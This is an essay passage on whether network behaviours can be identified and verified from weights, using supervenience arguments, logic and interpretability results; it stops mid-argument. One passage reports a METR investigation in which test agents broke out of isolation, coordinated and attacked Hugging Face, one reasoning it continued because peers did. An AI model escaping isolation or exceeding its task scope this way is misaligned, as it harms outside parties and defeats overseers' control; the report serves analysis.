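# Whether high-level behaviours of neural networks can be identified and checked in terms of their weights

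## Weights, behaviours and four separate questions

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition with numbers called weights. Programmers rarely choose the weights themselves. A training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. People who use or regulate a network mostly care about its high-level behaviours, such as whether it gives away passwords or flatters its users. Since the network computes its outputs from its inputs and its weights, any such behaviour should correspond to some condition on the weights, and an inspector with access to the weights should be able to look for it. The existence of such a condition is close to trivial, but whether an inspector could find it, write it down or check it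 is a much harder question.

### One forward pass

The architecture of a network is the fixed plan of its computation: how many layers it has, how many numbers pass from one layer to the next, which operations run in which order. The weights fill in the plan. In the basic kind of layer, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, define it, an affine transformation (multiply, then add) comes before an activation function:

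$$a = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per neuron, and $b$ is a list of further weights, called biases, with one per neuron. The function $\sigma$ acts on each result separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers $a$ are the layer's activations, which become the $x$ of the next layer. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

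Take a network with two inputs, a layer of two ReLU neurons, and one output neuron that only multiplies and adds. Let the first layer have

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the output neuron have weights 5 and 0.5 and bias −1. That makes nine weights in all. On the input (1, 2), the top neuron computes 2·1 − 3·2 + 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and the bottom neuron computes 1·1 + 2·2 − 1 = 4. The output is 5·0 + 0.5·4 − 1 = 1. On the input (2, 0) the activations are 5 and 1, and the output is 24.5. The weights stayed the same across the two runs and the activations changed. The weight 5 contributed nothing to the output on one input and 25 on the other.

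A language model works the same way, but with a more elaborate architecture (the transformer) and far more weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of the machine's memory during a run.

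### How many settings there are

Mathematical theory usually treats weights as real numbers, with unlimited decimals. Computers store them in formats with a fixed number of bits, so, as Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, point out, every weight and every intermediate result comes from a finite set. A 16-bit format has 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 bit patterns. The nine-weight network above therefore has at most 2<sup>144</sup> possible settings, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. For a billion weights the count is

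$$(2^{16})^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Multiplying the exponent by log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.301 shows that this number has about 4.8 billion digits in ordinary notation. Printing it at 3,000 digits to a page would take 1.6 million pages. Leaving out the bit patterns that encode infinities or errors would remove less than 0.3 per cent of the digits in either of the common 16-bit formats, half precision and bfloat16. The argument that every behaviour has a matching condition on the weights requires only that the number of settings be finite, which it is.

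The weights determine the outputs only if the architecture also fixes the order of the arithmetic. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so the grouping of a sum can change its value. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same weights. If the order is fixed, two networks with the same architecture can differ in their outputs only if their weights differ, a relation philosophers call supervenience.

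### What counts as a behaviour

A network with weights $\theta$ computes a function $f_\theta$. A behavioural property is true or false of $f_\theta$ over a stated range of inputs, regardless of how the network computes its outputs.

"Never outputs token *t* on inputs of up to *n* tokens" is nearly exact, but "outputs" still needs a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model, which returns only probabilities, from the surrounding system, which uses them to pick a token. A system that picks at random could occasionally produce almost any token. An exact version of the claim is that *t* is not the most probable next token after any input of up to *n* tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and *n* = 10, this claim covers about 10<sup>47</sup> inputs.

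"Is deceptive", by contrast, has no settled definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as open questions what deception is, what lying is, and whether current models have the cognitive states that either would require. Without a definition, nobody can match the predicate to a condition on the weights. One remedy is to substitute an exact stand-in, such as "denies having used a tool when the log in its input records that it did", and accept that any result then concerns the stand-in. Another is to insist that deception requires something like a belief or an intention. In that case it is no longer purely behavioural because, as Williams and colleagues note, many algorithms can produce the same input-output function, and two networks with identical outputs might then differ in whether they deceive. A condition on the weights could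 still distinguish them, since a network's internal states also depend on its weights, but a catalogue of outputs could not.

### If and only if

A weight-level correlate of a behavioural property is a condition $C$ on the weights such that, for every setting $\theta$ that the architecture allows, $C(\theta)$ holds if and only if $f_\theta$ has the property. An inspector needs both directions of this equivalence to conclude that a network has the property when $C(\theta)$ holds and lacks it when $C(\theta)$ fails.

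Consider a single ReLU neuron with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, bias $b$, and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the unwanted behaviour is an output above zero on at least one of the four possible inputs. The neuron has this behaviour if and only if

$$b + \max(0, w_1) + \max(0, w_2) > 0$$

because the largest sum it can reach comes from switching on exactly those inputs whose weights are positive.

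One simple check is whether $b$ is positive. This never raises a false alarm, since a neuron with a positive bias gives a positive output when both inputs are 0. But it misses the neuron with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$ and $b = -1$, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Another check is to flag any neuron in which at least one of the three numbers is positive. This misses no neuron that can give a positive output, because numbers at or below zero cannot add up to a positive one. However, it wrongly flags the neuron with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -3$ and $b = -2$, where the sum never gets above −1.

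The claim "if the condition holds, the behaviour is present" rules out false alarms, and the claim "if the behaviour is present, the condition holds" rules out misses. Someone certifying a model as safe should worry most about misses, while someone about to withdraw a product because of the check has more reason to worry about false alarms.

Researchers who explain individual weights face the same two requirements. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* concerns language models in which most weights are exactly zero, and proposes a short account of when each remaining weight is active. Removing a weight should make the model perform worse in the cases where the weight is active according to its account, and should change nothing in the other cases. Without the check on inactive cases, an account could pass by being too broad.

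### Four questions

About any behavioural property of any network, then, one can ask four things:

1. Does a weight-level correlate exist?
2. Can anyone locate it, or at least the weights on which it depends?
3. Can anyone state it at a length that a person or a program could use?
4. Can anyone verify it, which means showing both that it matches the behaviour over the whole range of inputs and that a particular network meets it?

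For the single neuron, the answer is yes every time. With 100 binary inputs instead of two, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>, but the inequality has only 101 terms. (Rounding can make the result wrong when the sum is very close to zero.) This shortcut fails once there is a second layer, because the activations that reach the output neuron all depend on the same inputs, so one can no longer choose the worst value for each activation separately.

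Proving that some setting of a network's weights produces a behaviour can give little help in finding that setting, as research on robustness shows. A classifier is robust if small changes to its input do not change its answer. Hwang and colleagues proved that if an ideal robust classifier exists, then some floating-point network makes exactly the same predictions and has a simple proof of its robustness. Yet they report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best provably robust networks scored below 63 per cent, while ordinary ones scored more than 99 per cent.

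Having the weights does not close gaps of this kind. Many people have them. In October 2026, for example, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this situation a paradox, because researchers know every low-level fact about a network and can repeat any experiment on it perfectly, but still do not understand it.

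Location is hard because the weights are unlabelled. A weight describes how some activations affect others, so, as Olah argues, nobody can interpret it without knowing what those activations stand for. Statement is hard because the full list of weights, though a complete description of what the network does, contains a trillion numbers and is no use to a reader who wants to know about passwords. Access helps most with verification, because an inspector can run the network on any input and see the output. But each run shows the behaviour on only one input, and the modest range above contains 10<sup>47</sup> inputs.

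The task may still be possible. Olah points out that engineers who reverse engineer compiled software face the same difficulty and often succeed, because code describes a program's behaviour over a vast space of inputs without growing as that space grows. A network's weights are also a finite description, but Olah adds that this helps only if someone manages to understand them.

### Studying activations and studying weights

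Interpretability is the research field that tries to meet that condition. *Unboxing the Black Box (2025)* defines its mechanistic branch as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, though most current work covers only fragments of a network. Researchers look for circuits (parts of the computation that produce a particular behaviour) and sometimes test them by causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler algorithm under matching interventions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)* observes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Much of the work runs the network on sampled inputs and studies the activations. *Weights Read and Write Features (2026)* contrasts this with work that tries to recover structure from the weights themselves. Activations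 show only what happened on the inputs tried, so a researcher who sampled only inputs like (1, 2) in the nine-weight network would conclude that the weight 5 does nothing. The weights apply to every input, but they show only which parts of the network could influence others, not which of those influences ever matter.

*Circuit Insights (2025)* gives an example of the second problem in a real language model. It concerns two features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to something recognisable in the text. The tokens with the strongest weight connections to the later feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". These were essentially random, and none of them activated the feature when the researchers ran the model on them. The later feature takes its input from the earlier one, which responds directly to its preferred token. This connection was also present in the weights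 and was extremely strong. From the weights alone, it would have been hard to tell this true link from the spurious ones.

A model could interpret the weights instead of a person. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers do not train a model to map weights to interpretations if weights and architecture fully specify behaviour. *Weight Oracles* (2026) does roughly this with language models fine-tuned to read raw weights, but does not test its hypothesis that the structure found in small networks remains as recoverable in large language models.

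General-purpose models can already do some of this without special training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, and it identified the game as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reports that the prompt had told the model what each input channel represented. Ahmed tried a harder version with Claude Opus 5.5, giving it every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 each, without class names. Claude did local arithmetic well and worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But it mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one that sorts CIFAR-10 animal photographs. Ahmed also scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network within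 each layer's arrays, which destroyed its accuracy. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90 to 45 per cent.

Those were mostly single runs on one model, and they do not refute the Breakout result. They suggest that a correct answer about a network can come from its size and shape and a good memory for public datasets, with little use of the weights' values. The loose properties look even harder. Takehi and colleagues also asked the model which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear. According to Ahmed, it could not answer from the weights alone, but succeeded once it could inspect the two models' attention patterns, which are activations.

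## The argument that every behaviour has a matching condition on the weights

Takehi and colleagues and Ahmed tested whether a language model could locate a behaviour in a network's weights. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers asking how minds depend on brains had worked out the argument that there is always something to locate. It fits neural networks better than brains because engineers know what all the lower-level facts about a network are and can count their possible arrangements.

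### From supervenience to a list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates supervenience with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas. Authorship and price do not supervene on it, because El Greco did not paint the copy and it will sell for less. Similarly, two networks with the same weights compute the same outputs, but one could have learned from hospital records while the other got its weights some other way.

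Supervenience comes in several strengths. Weak supervenience compares things within one possible world, meaning one complete way that everything might be, while strong supervenience compares things across any two possible worlds. The encyclopedia's example is people who assert exactly the same statements. Within one world, either all of them have said something true or none has, but people in different worlds can differ in this because the facts differ. A third kind, global supervenience, compares whole worlds. The necessity also varies in force. Thermal and electrical conductivity go together in metals because of a law of nature, but might not under other laws. The link between weights and outputs is arithmetic, which is the same in every possible world. So once the architecture and the order of the additions are fixed, what a network computes supervenes on its weights in the strong sense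 and with the greatest possible force.

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all lists of $n$ weights that an architecture allows, and let $P$ be any behavioural property.

1. If two networks have the same setting $\theta$, they compute the same function $f_\theta$, so either both have $P$ or neither does.
2. Every particular setting $\theta^*$ has a complete description, which gives the value of each weight:
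$$D_{\theta^*}(\theta):\quad \theta_1 = \theta^*_1 \ \text{ and } \ \theta_2 = \theta^*_2 \ \text{ and } \ \dots \ \text{ and } \ \theta_n = \theta^*_n$$
3. Take the complete description of every setting in $\Theta$ whose network has $P$, and join them all with "or". Call the result $C_P$. This is the disjunctive correlate of $P$.
4. $C_P$ is true of exactly the networks that have $P$. If a network has $P$, its own description is on the list, so $C_P$ is true of it. If $C_P$ is true of a network, its weights match some listed setting, and by step 1 it has $P$ as well.
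5. With 16 bits per weight, $\Theta$ has at most $2^{16n}$ members. The list therefore ends somewhere, and $C_P$ is a finite sentence.

Supervenience matters only in the second half of step 4. Suppose two machines run the same weights but add numbers in different orders, and only the first produces the behaviour. The list must include those weights because the first machine shows the behaviour, so it wrongly flags the second. Anyone who wants to show that a behaviour has no correlate in the weights should therefore look for two systems with identical weights, only one of which shows the behaviour. Philosophers use this strategy widely, and according to the encyclopedia, McLaughlin calls it the argument by appeal to a false implied supervenience thesis.

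Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, sets out the construction for any objects and any two families of properties. For each higher-level property, he takes the complete lower-level descriptions of all the objects that have it and forms their disjunction. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had published an argument of this type by 1978 and gave its best-known version in 1984. Glanzberg (2018), in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, divides Kim's version into three stages. Kim first builds the disjunction as a stand-in for the higher-level property. He then uses strong supervenience to show that the two apply to the same things in every possible world. Finally, he concludes that the higher-level property reduces to the lower-level ones, though only in a "somewhat attenuated sense".

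Frank Jackson made a bolder argument in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He argued that ethical facts supervene on descriptive facts, so each ethical predicate has a descriptive one that necessarily applies to the same things, and ethical properties are therefore descriptive properties. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that the existence of these matching predicates follows only from supervenience claims that are stronger, and more dubious, than the one Jackson cites. This objection is a serious problem in ethics but much less of one here, because the strong claim concerns only what a fixed series of multiplications and additions will yield.

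In 1975 Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson defended a version of physicalism in which the physical facts determine all other facts, but the other sciences do not reduce to physics. Their way of separating determination from definition works only if there are infinitely many possibilities.

### Twelve settings out of 27

An example small enough to write out shows how much the five steps deliver. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 exactly when

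$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

and outputs 0 otherwise. Let each of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ be −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 settings, and each faces four possible inputs, so 108 small sums are enough to find every setting that never outputs 1.

| $b$ | Pairs ($w_1$, $w_2$) with which the unit never outputs 1 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) | 4 |
| −1 | every pair except (1, 1) | 8 |

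The disjunctive correlate of "never outputs 1" has twelve items. It begins "$w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$ and $b = 0$, or $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$, or …" and contains 36 equations in all. The same twelve settings are also the only ones for which

$$b + \max(0, w_1) + \max(0, w_2) \le 0$$

As with the single ReLU neuron earlier, the left-hand side is the largest sum the unit can reach. When $b$ is 1, this sum is at least 1, so the condition fails. When $b$ is 0, the condition holds only if neither weight is positive. When $b$ is −1, one weight may be 1, but not both. An inspector can apply the inequality to a new unit without running any input. For example, if $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = -1$, the largest sum is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so the unit never outputs 1.

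The list and the inequality are true of the same units, but they have different origins. The list comes from the five steps, which work identically for every behaviour and require no idea of how the unit works. The inequality comes from noticing how the unit adds up its inputs. With more inputs the two soon differ enormously in size. For $n$ inputs, the settings that never output 1 are those with $b = 0$ and no positive weight, of which there are $2^n$, and those with $b = -1$ and at most one positive weight, of which there are $2^n + n2^{n-1}$. The total is

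$$2^n\left(2 + \frac{n}{2}\right)$$

For three inputs, that makes 28 of the 81 settings. For 100 inputs, the list has about 6.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> items, while the inequality has 101 terms.

The inequality also carries over to units of other sizes, whereas someone has to compile a new list for each size. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2025) draws the same contrast in logic: if one thing depends on another, some function linking them can always be found ad hoc within a given structure, but a definition that works across all the structures is a further achievement. The argument from supervenience guarantees only the ad hoc kind of link, so it gives no reason to expect that "flatters its users" has anything like the inequality.

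The example also shows multiple realisability, meaning that different weights can compute the same function. The 27 settings compute only 13 different functions, and twelve of the settings compute the function that always gives 0. A behavioural property of this unit is a selection from the 13 functions, so there are 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 such properties. A condition on the weights is a selection from the 27 settings, so there are 2<sup>27</sup>, or about 134 million, such conditions. Every property has a matching condition, however arbitrary the property may be. The great majority of conditions match no behavioural property, because they include one setting and exclude another that computes the same function.

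The other feature is that units with nearby settings can behave quite differently. With all three numbers at 0, the unit never outputs 1, but if $b$ rises to 1, it always does. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes ordinary supervenience, which concerns exact likeness, from a similarity-based kind, which requires things that are much alike at the lower level to be much alike at the higher one. Neither implies the other. Networks certainly have the ordinary kind, so a copy of a safe network is safe, but an inspector can't infer anything from that alone about a network whose weights are only close to those of a safe one.

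### The next network

Step 3 draws its list from every setting of the weights that the architecture allows. Listing only the networks that somebody has built would take far less work, but the shorter list would be nearly useless, even though it would be true of all those networks.

Suppose engineers have built three of the units above, and write their settings as ($w_1$, $w_2$, $b$). The units (0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, −1) never output 1, and the unit (1, 1, 0) sometimes does. A list of the first two correctly identifies which existing units never output 1. Now someone builds (−1, 0, −1), which never outputs 1 either but is not on the list. The shorter condition $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ also fits the original three units, since it is true of the first two and false of the third. But it is also true of (1, −1, 0), which outputs 1 when only the first input is on, so the condition matched the behaviour only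 because no unit like this had been built.

Butterfield describes the corresponding problem in philosophy. Supervenience claims that cover only actual objects tend to be trivially true. Probably no two actual paintings are physically identical, for example, so no two are physically identical but differ in beauty. The remedy is to include possible objects, which is why Kim needed his second stage, from things that happen to go together to things that must. Independently trained networks are like the paintings, since two training runs from different random starts practically never end with the same weights. Any further training also changes the weights. An inspector is therefore nearly always looking at a network that is not on any earlier list, so the list has to cover all $2^{16n}$ possible weight settings to be useful.

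### Infinite lists and Beth's theorem

The list is finite on a computer, but the philosophers who first used the construction mostly could not assume this. Brandom remarks in notes for a course on Jackson's book that there are presumably infinitely many possible worlds, which is why Jackson allows that his descriptive predicates may need a language with infinitely long sentences. Kim saw no special difficulty in this and compared it to forming infinite unions of sets.

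Glanzberg shows that allowing infinitely long combinations of properties lets in arbitrary ones. Suppose the lower-level properties are intervals on a line, such as "lies between 0 and 1". No single interval picks out one number, but the conjunction of all the intervals that contain a given number does. Once each number has its own infinite conjunction, an infinite disjunction can define any set of numbers, including sets whose members have nothing in common. Physicalists who accept all infinitely long combinations must therefore accept a physical property for any collection of objects that these combinations can single out, even if the objects share only a moral quality or a place on some random list. Glanzberg concludes that anyone who allows infinite combinations has to restrict them, and that choosing the restriction is itself a hard metaphysical question. Weights that were true real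 numbers would raise the same question. It does not arise for weights in a 16-bit format, because 16 yes-or-no facts specify each weight. Arbitrary selections remain possible, as the 134 million conditions on the small unit show, but finite sentences can state them.

Logicians have a deeper result on when supervenience brings a definition with it. The Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth proved it in 1953, for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" in which the last two range over objects. Take a theory $T$ whose vocabulary consists of some base terms and one further predicate $P$. A model of $T$ is any structure in which all the sentences of $T$ are true. $P$ is implicitly definable if any two models with the same objects and the same interpretation of the base terms also agree on which objects are $P$. This is supervenience in logical dress.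 $P$ is explicitly definable if there is one finite formula $\varphi$, in the base terms alone, such that $T$ implies

$$\forall x\,\big(P(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)\big)$$

An explicit definition of $P$ makes $P$ implicitly definable. Beth proved the converse, that if the base terms determine $P$ in every model, then some finite formula defines $P$.

The theorem sets no limit on the length of $\varphi$. Butterfield uses this to weaken the common conviction that nobody could define beauty in physical terms. He writes that if a definition can be a billion pages long, nobody can be so sure that none exists.

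Hellman and Thompson avoided this collapse of determination into definition by rejecting one of the theorem's assumptions, that the structures being compared are all the models of some first-order theory. Any such theory that includes arithmetic also has unintended models, with extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones, and scientists have good reason to exclude these. Once they do, the base terms can determine a predicate that they cannot define. Butterfield reports Hellman and Thompson's example, truth in arithmetic. The meanings of zero, successor, addition and multiplication determine which arithmetical sentences are true, but Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula picks out the code numbers of the true ones.

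A case like Tarski's cannot arise for a network with finitely many settings, because any set of those settings has a finite definition, which is in principle just a list of its members. That list is already an explicit definition, so Beth's theorem is unnecessary here. Step 4 proves both directions in a few lines, without any background theory.

### Doubts about "or"

Steps 2 and 3 assume that joining conditions on the weights with "and" or "or" gives another condition on the weights. Philosophers call this Boolean closure, which strictly covers "not" as well. For the small unit, there are nine elementary facts of the form "this weight has this value", and none of them guarantees that the unit never outputs 1. Even $b = -1$ does not, because the unit can still output 1 when both other weights are 1. Writing a complete description of the unit therefore requires "and", and combining the twelve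 descriptions into one condition requires "or".

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two reasons for doubt. First, it is controversial whether these operations produce properties, and the answer depends on what a property is. If properties are the meanings of predicates, then "is a haircut or a halibut" expresses one. If they are universals, real features that things literally share, as David Armstrong held, there may be no such property. If a property is a way that a thing might be, closure fails, because it would make "F and not F" a property, and most philosophers think nothing could be that way. Second, people are often interested in sets of properties that are not closed. Cats are neither igneous, sedimentary nor metamorphic, but nobody counts that as a geological property of cats. Kim strongly defended closure, arguing that rejecting it would wreak havoc with scientific theorising.

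These doubts matter less than they seem to for the claim that a matching condition exists. A weight-level correlate need only be a test, and a computer can run a test with "or" in it as easily as one without. The doubts do count against the step from "there is a test that exactly these networks pass" to "these networks have something in common", which in Kim's terms is the step from the second stage to the third. Whether a very long disjunction should count as a finding is a separate dispute.

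### What the weights leave out

The first step holds for properties of $f_\theta$. But much of what people call behaviour depends on more than $f_\theta$, so two systems with the same weights can differ in it, which shows that it does not supervene on the weights.

Differences in prompts and tools are the plainest reason that copies of one model can behave differently. Two copies can run under different standing instructions, and one may refuse a request that the other grants. Only a copy with access to an email account can send messages from it without permission. Random sampling can also make copies behave differently, even when everything else is the same. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in a thousand responses on average, and two copies each produce a thousand responses, then in almost half of such pairs only one copy will have given the answer. The order of the additions can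 also make copies differ, on a smaller scale.

Facts about the world are a less obvious case. The sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan" was true in 2021, but the city went back to its old name, Astana, in September 2022. A network that produced this sentence in both 2021 and 2023 output a truth the first time and a falsehood the second, with no change to its weights. This parallels the encyclopedia's example of people who assert the same statements. Copies of the network at any one time are alike in whether they output falsehoods, but copies at different times or in different possible worlds can differ. "Outputs falsehoods" therefore supervenes on the weights only weakly.

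Van Benthem cites a theorem in logic for a closely related situation, in which the base terms settle $P$ within each model but not across models. The theory then implies a disjunction of definitions of $P$, but no single definition is guaranteed to hold in every model. In his example, $P$ coincides with $L$ in some models and with not-$L$ in the others. Similarly, for a network that always names either Nur-Sultan or Astana as Kazakhstan's capital, "answers falsely" coincides with "answers Astana" in 2021 and with "answers Nur-Sultan" in 2023. Each year has its own list of weight settings that produce false answers, and an inspector cannot determine the year from the weights.

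Philosophers of mind have written extensively about dependence of this kind. In 1975 Hilary Putnam described a Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there and a duplicate here could have identical brains and still have thoughts about different liquids. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that social surroundings can make a similar difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* gives the usual conclusion that the content of a mental state supervenes only on a set of features that includes some features of the environment. Philosophers call such content wide. Some reject these cases on the ground that the duplicates may not be possible, but this objection doesn't apply to networks, which people duplicate every day.

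A password is wide in the same sense. A string of characters is a password because some server accepts it. Two companies may run copies of the same model, and both copies may output the same string, which opens the payroll system at one company but nothing at the other. So "never outputs a password" does not supervene on the weights until someone specifies which strings count. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives an example in which the relevant fact may not exist yet. A system helps a drug company to optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous.

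Other agents are the hardest part of the context to describe. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, on several models, through a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The attack grew quickly after one agent found a way to extract data from the platform's servers and another reproduced the method and posted it. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. A test of this kind does not retrain the models, so the messages had changed but the weights had not. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent, which noted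 that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave two reasons for continuing, that the task was impossible and "peers doing it".

METR also judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, though it adds that the milestones' difficulty is hard to estimate without further experiments. Some agents took part in trials that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would be useful to the rest. Carrying out such a trial and passing on the result is a property of several networks and a channel between them, not of any single $f_\theta$. Großmann argues more generally that systems can each be aligned with human intentions and still form a harmful collective, so checking each one separately does not establish how the collective will act.

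### Fixing the context or widening the base

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply to most of these objections that the property was badly stated, and that a better statement would either specify the context or cover a range of contexts. A network's function already takes as input all the text that reaches the network, including prompts, replies from tools and messages from other agents. Its outputs are probabilities, which do not depend on the outcome of sampling. Many behaviours therefore have a closely related version that is determined by the weights.

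| Behaviour as people describe it | What else it depends on | Nearest property of the network's function |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away this password | prompt | after some prompt of up to *n* tokens, the password is the most probable continuation |
| Gave a forbidden answer last week | sampling, number of users | gives the answer a probability above one in a thousand on some prompt in a stated set |
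| Deletes files without permission | tools | ranks the delete command first after some tool reply of up to *n* tokens |
| Joins an attack with other agents | messages, other networks | ranks the attacking command first after some set of messages of up to *n* tokens |
| Outputs falsehoods | facts | outputs one of the sentences on a fixed list |

By the five steps, every property in the last column has a disjunctive correlate once the arithmetic is also fixed. But none of these properties exactly matches the behaviour in the first column. The file-deleting network may never receive the tool reply that would trigger the deletion, and the list of false sentences goes out of date.

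When the defender fixes one context instead of covering many, the result can mislead in the other direction. If the second input of the small unit is treated as its prompt, and everyone who tests the unit leaves that input at 0, then "never outputs 1 in this context" is true of 15 settings: the original 12 plus (0, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1). An inspector with a perfect list for the tested context would pass those three, but each of them can output 1 when the second input is 1.

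The broader treatment does not work for falsehood either, because nearly every network that outputs statements of fact would output something false in some possible state of the world. The defender has to widen the base instead, so that it includes the state of the world as well as the weights. Each item on the list then pairs a setting of the weights with a set of circumstances in which a network with that setting shows the behaviour.

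This preserves supervenience but creates three problems. First, the condition is no longer on the weights alone, so someone who has only the weights cannot check it. Second, the list may no longer be finite, because states of the world, unlike weights, do not come in a fixed number of bits. All the questions about infinite disjunctions and the assumptions of Beth's theorem would then apply again. Third, the claim may become empty. Butterfield complains that philosophers often speak of an "atom-for-atom duplicate" without saying which properties the duplicates must share, so the base can expand unnoticed to include whatever is needed. If an engineer may add to the base whenever two copies of a network behave differently, no observation could show that a behaviour fails to supervene on it. For the claim to have content, the engineer has to say in advance what the base contains, for instance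 these weights, this decoding rule, this hardware and these tools.

### Borderline cases

Step 3 also assumes that each setting of the weights either has the property or lacks it, but "sycophantic", "helpful" and "deceptive" have borderline cases. The list of settings that have the property therefore has no sharp boundary. Supervenience still holds, because two networks with the same weights are equally sycophantic under the same standard and in the same context, even if the term is vague.

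Which settings of the small unit "rarely output 1" depends on what "rarely" means. Twelve settings output 1 on none of the four inputs, four on one input, four on two, three on three and four on all of them. If "rarely" means never, 12 settings have the behaviour. If it means on at most one input in four, 16 do, and if it means on at most half of them, 20 do. Eight settings are therefore borderline, since they count under some of these readings but not others. Each reading has an exactly matching condition on the weights, but the argument gives no reason to prefer one reading, because it takes the boundary of the behaviour as given and defines the condition to match.

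In a large network, the boundary will look arbitrary. Someone could turn a clearly sycophantic model into a clearly blunt one with the same architecture by changing one bit at a time, in at most $16n$ steps. If the list of sycophantic settings is exact, at least one of those steps crosses the boundary. The models on either side of that step differ in a single weight and might give the same answer to nearly every question anybody would think to ask. Whoever draws up the list has to choose a cutoff, such as agreeing with a user's wrong answer on more than one in ten of a fixed set of questions.

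Standards of this kind also change over time. Großmann notes that views on acceptable speech have changed within decades, and suggests that wide use of AI systems may change the norms by which people judge them. A predicate like "offensive" is therefore both vague and wide. A list of the offensive settings would be correct only for a particular date, as is the list for the capital of Kazakhstan.

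## Whether a very long list of weight settings identifies anything

The disjunctive correlate of a behaviour is true of exactly the right networks, but it is hard to see what anybody would learn from it. Philosophers first made this complaint about minds. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that anyone who identified pain with a brain state would have to find a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He thought there was probably no such state, because different animals realise pain in different ways. He recognised that an opponent could join the various states with "or" and call the result one state, but wrote that this "does not have to be taken seriously". *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim 1992) points out that Putnam gave no hint why not. Much of the later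 dispute was an attempt to supply the reason.

### The square peg

In 1975 Putnam gave the example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, because the diagonal of each face is about 1.33 inches. Putnam held that this explanation is better than a description of every molecule in the peg and the board, since it is more general and would still hold if the molecules were different. The small unit with 27 settings described earlier can be explained in the same two ways. One explanation of why the setting (1, −1, −1) never outputs 1 is that its largest possible sum is not above zero. The other is that its numbers are 1, −1 and −1, and working through the four inputs confirms that these never produce a 1. The first explanation also covers eleven other settings.

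Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. The colour of the peg explains nothing, whereas the molecules explain the result in more detail than Putnam wanted. Sometimes people need the detail. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, $A_1$ or $A_2$. A smoker's probability of cancer is then an average:

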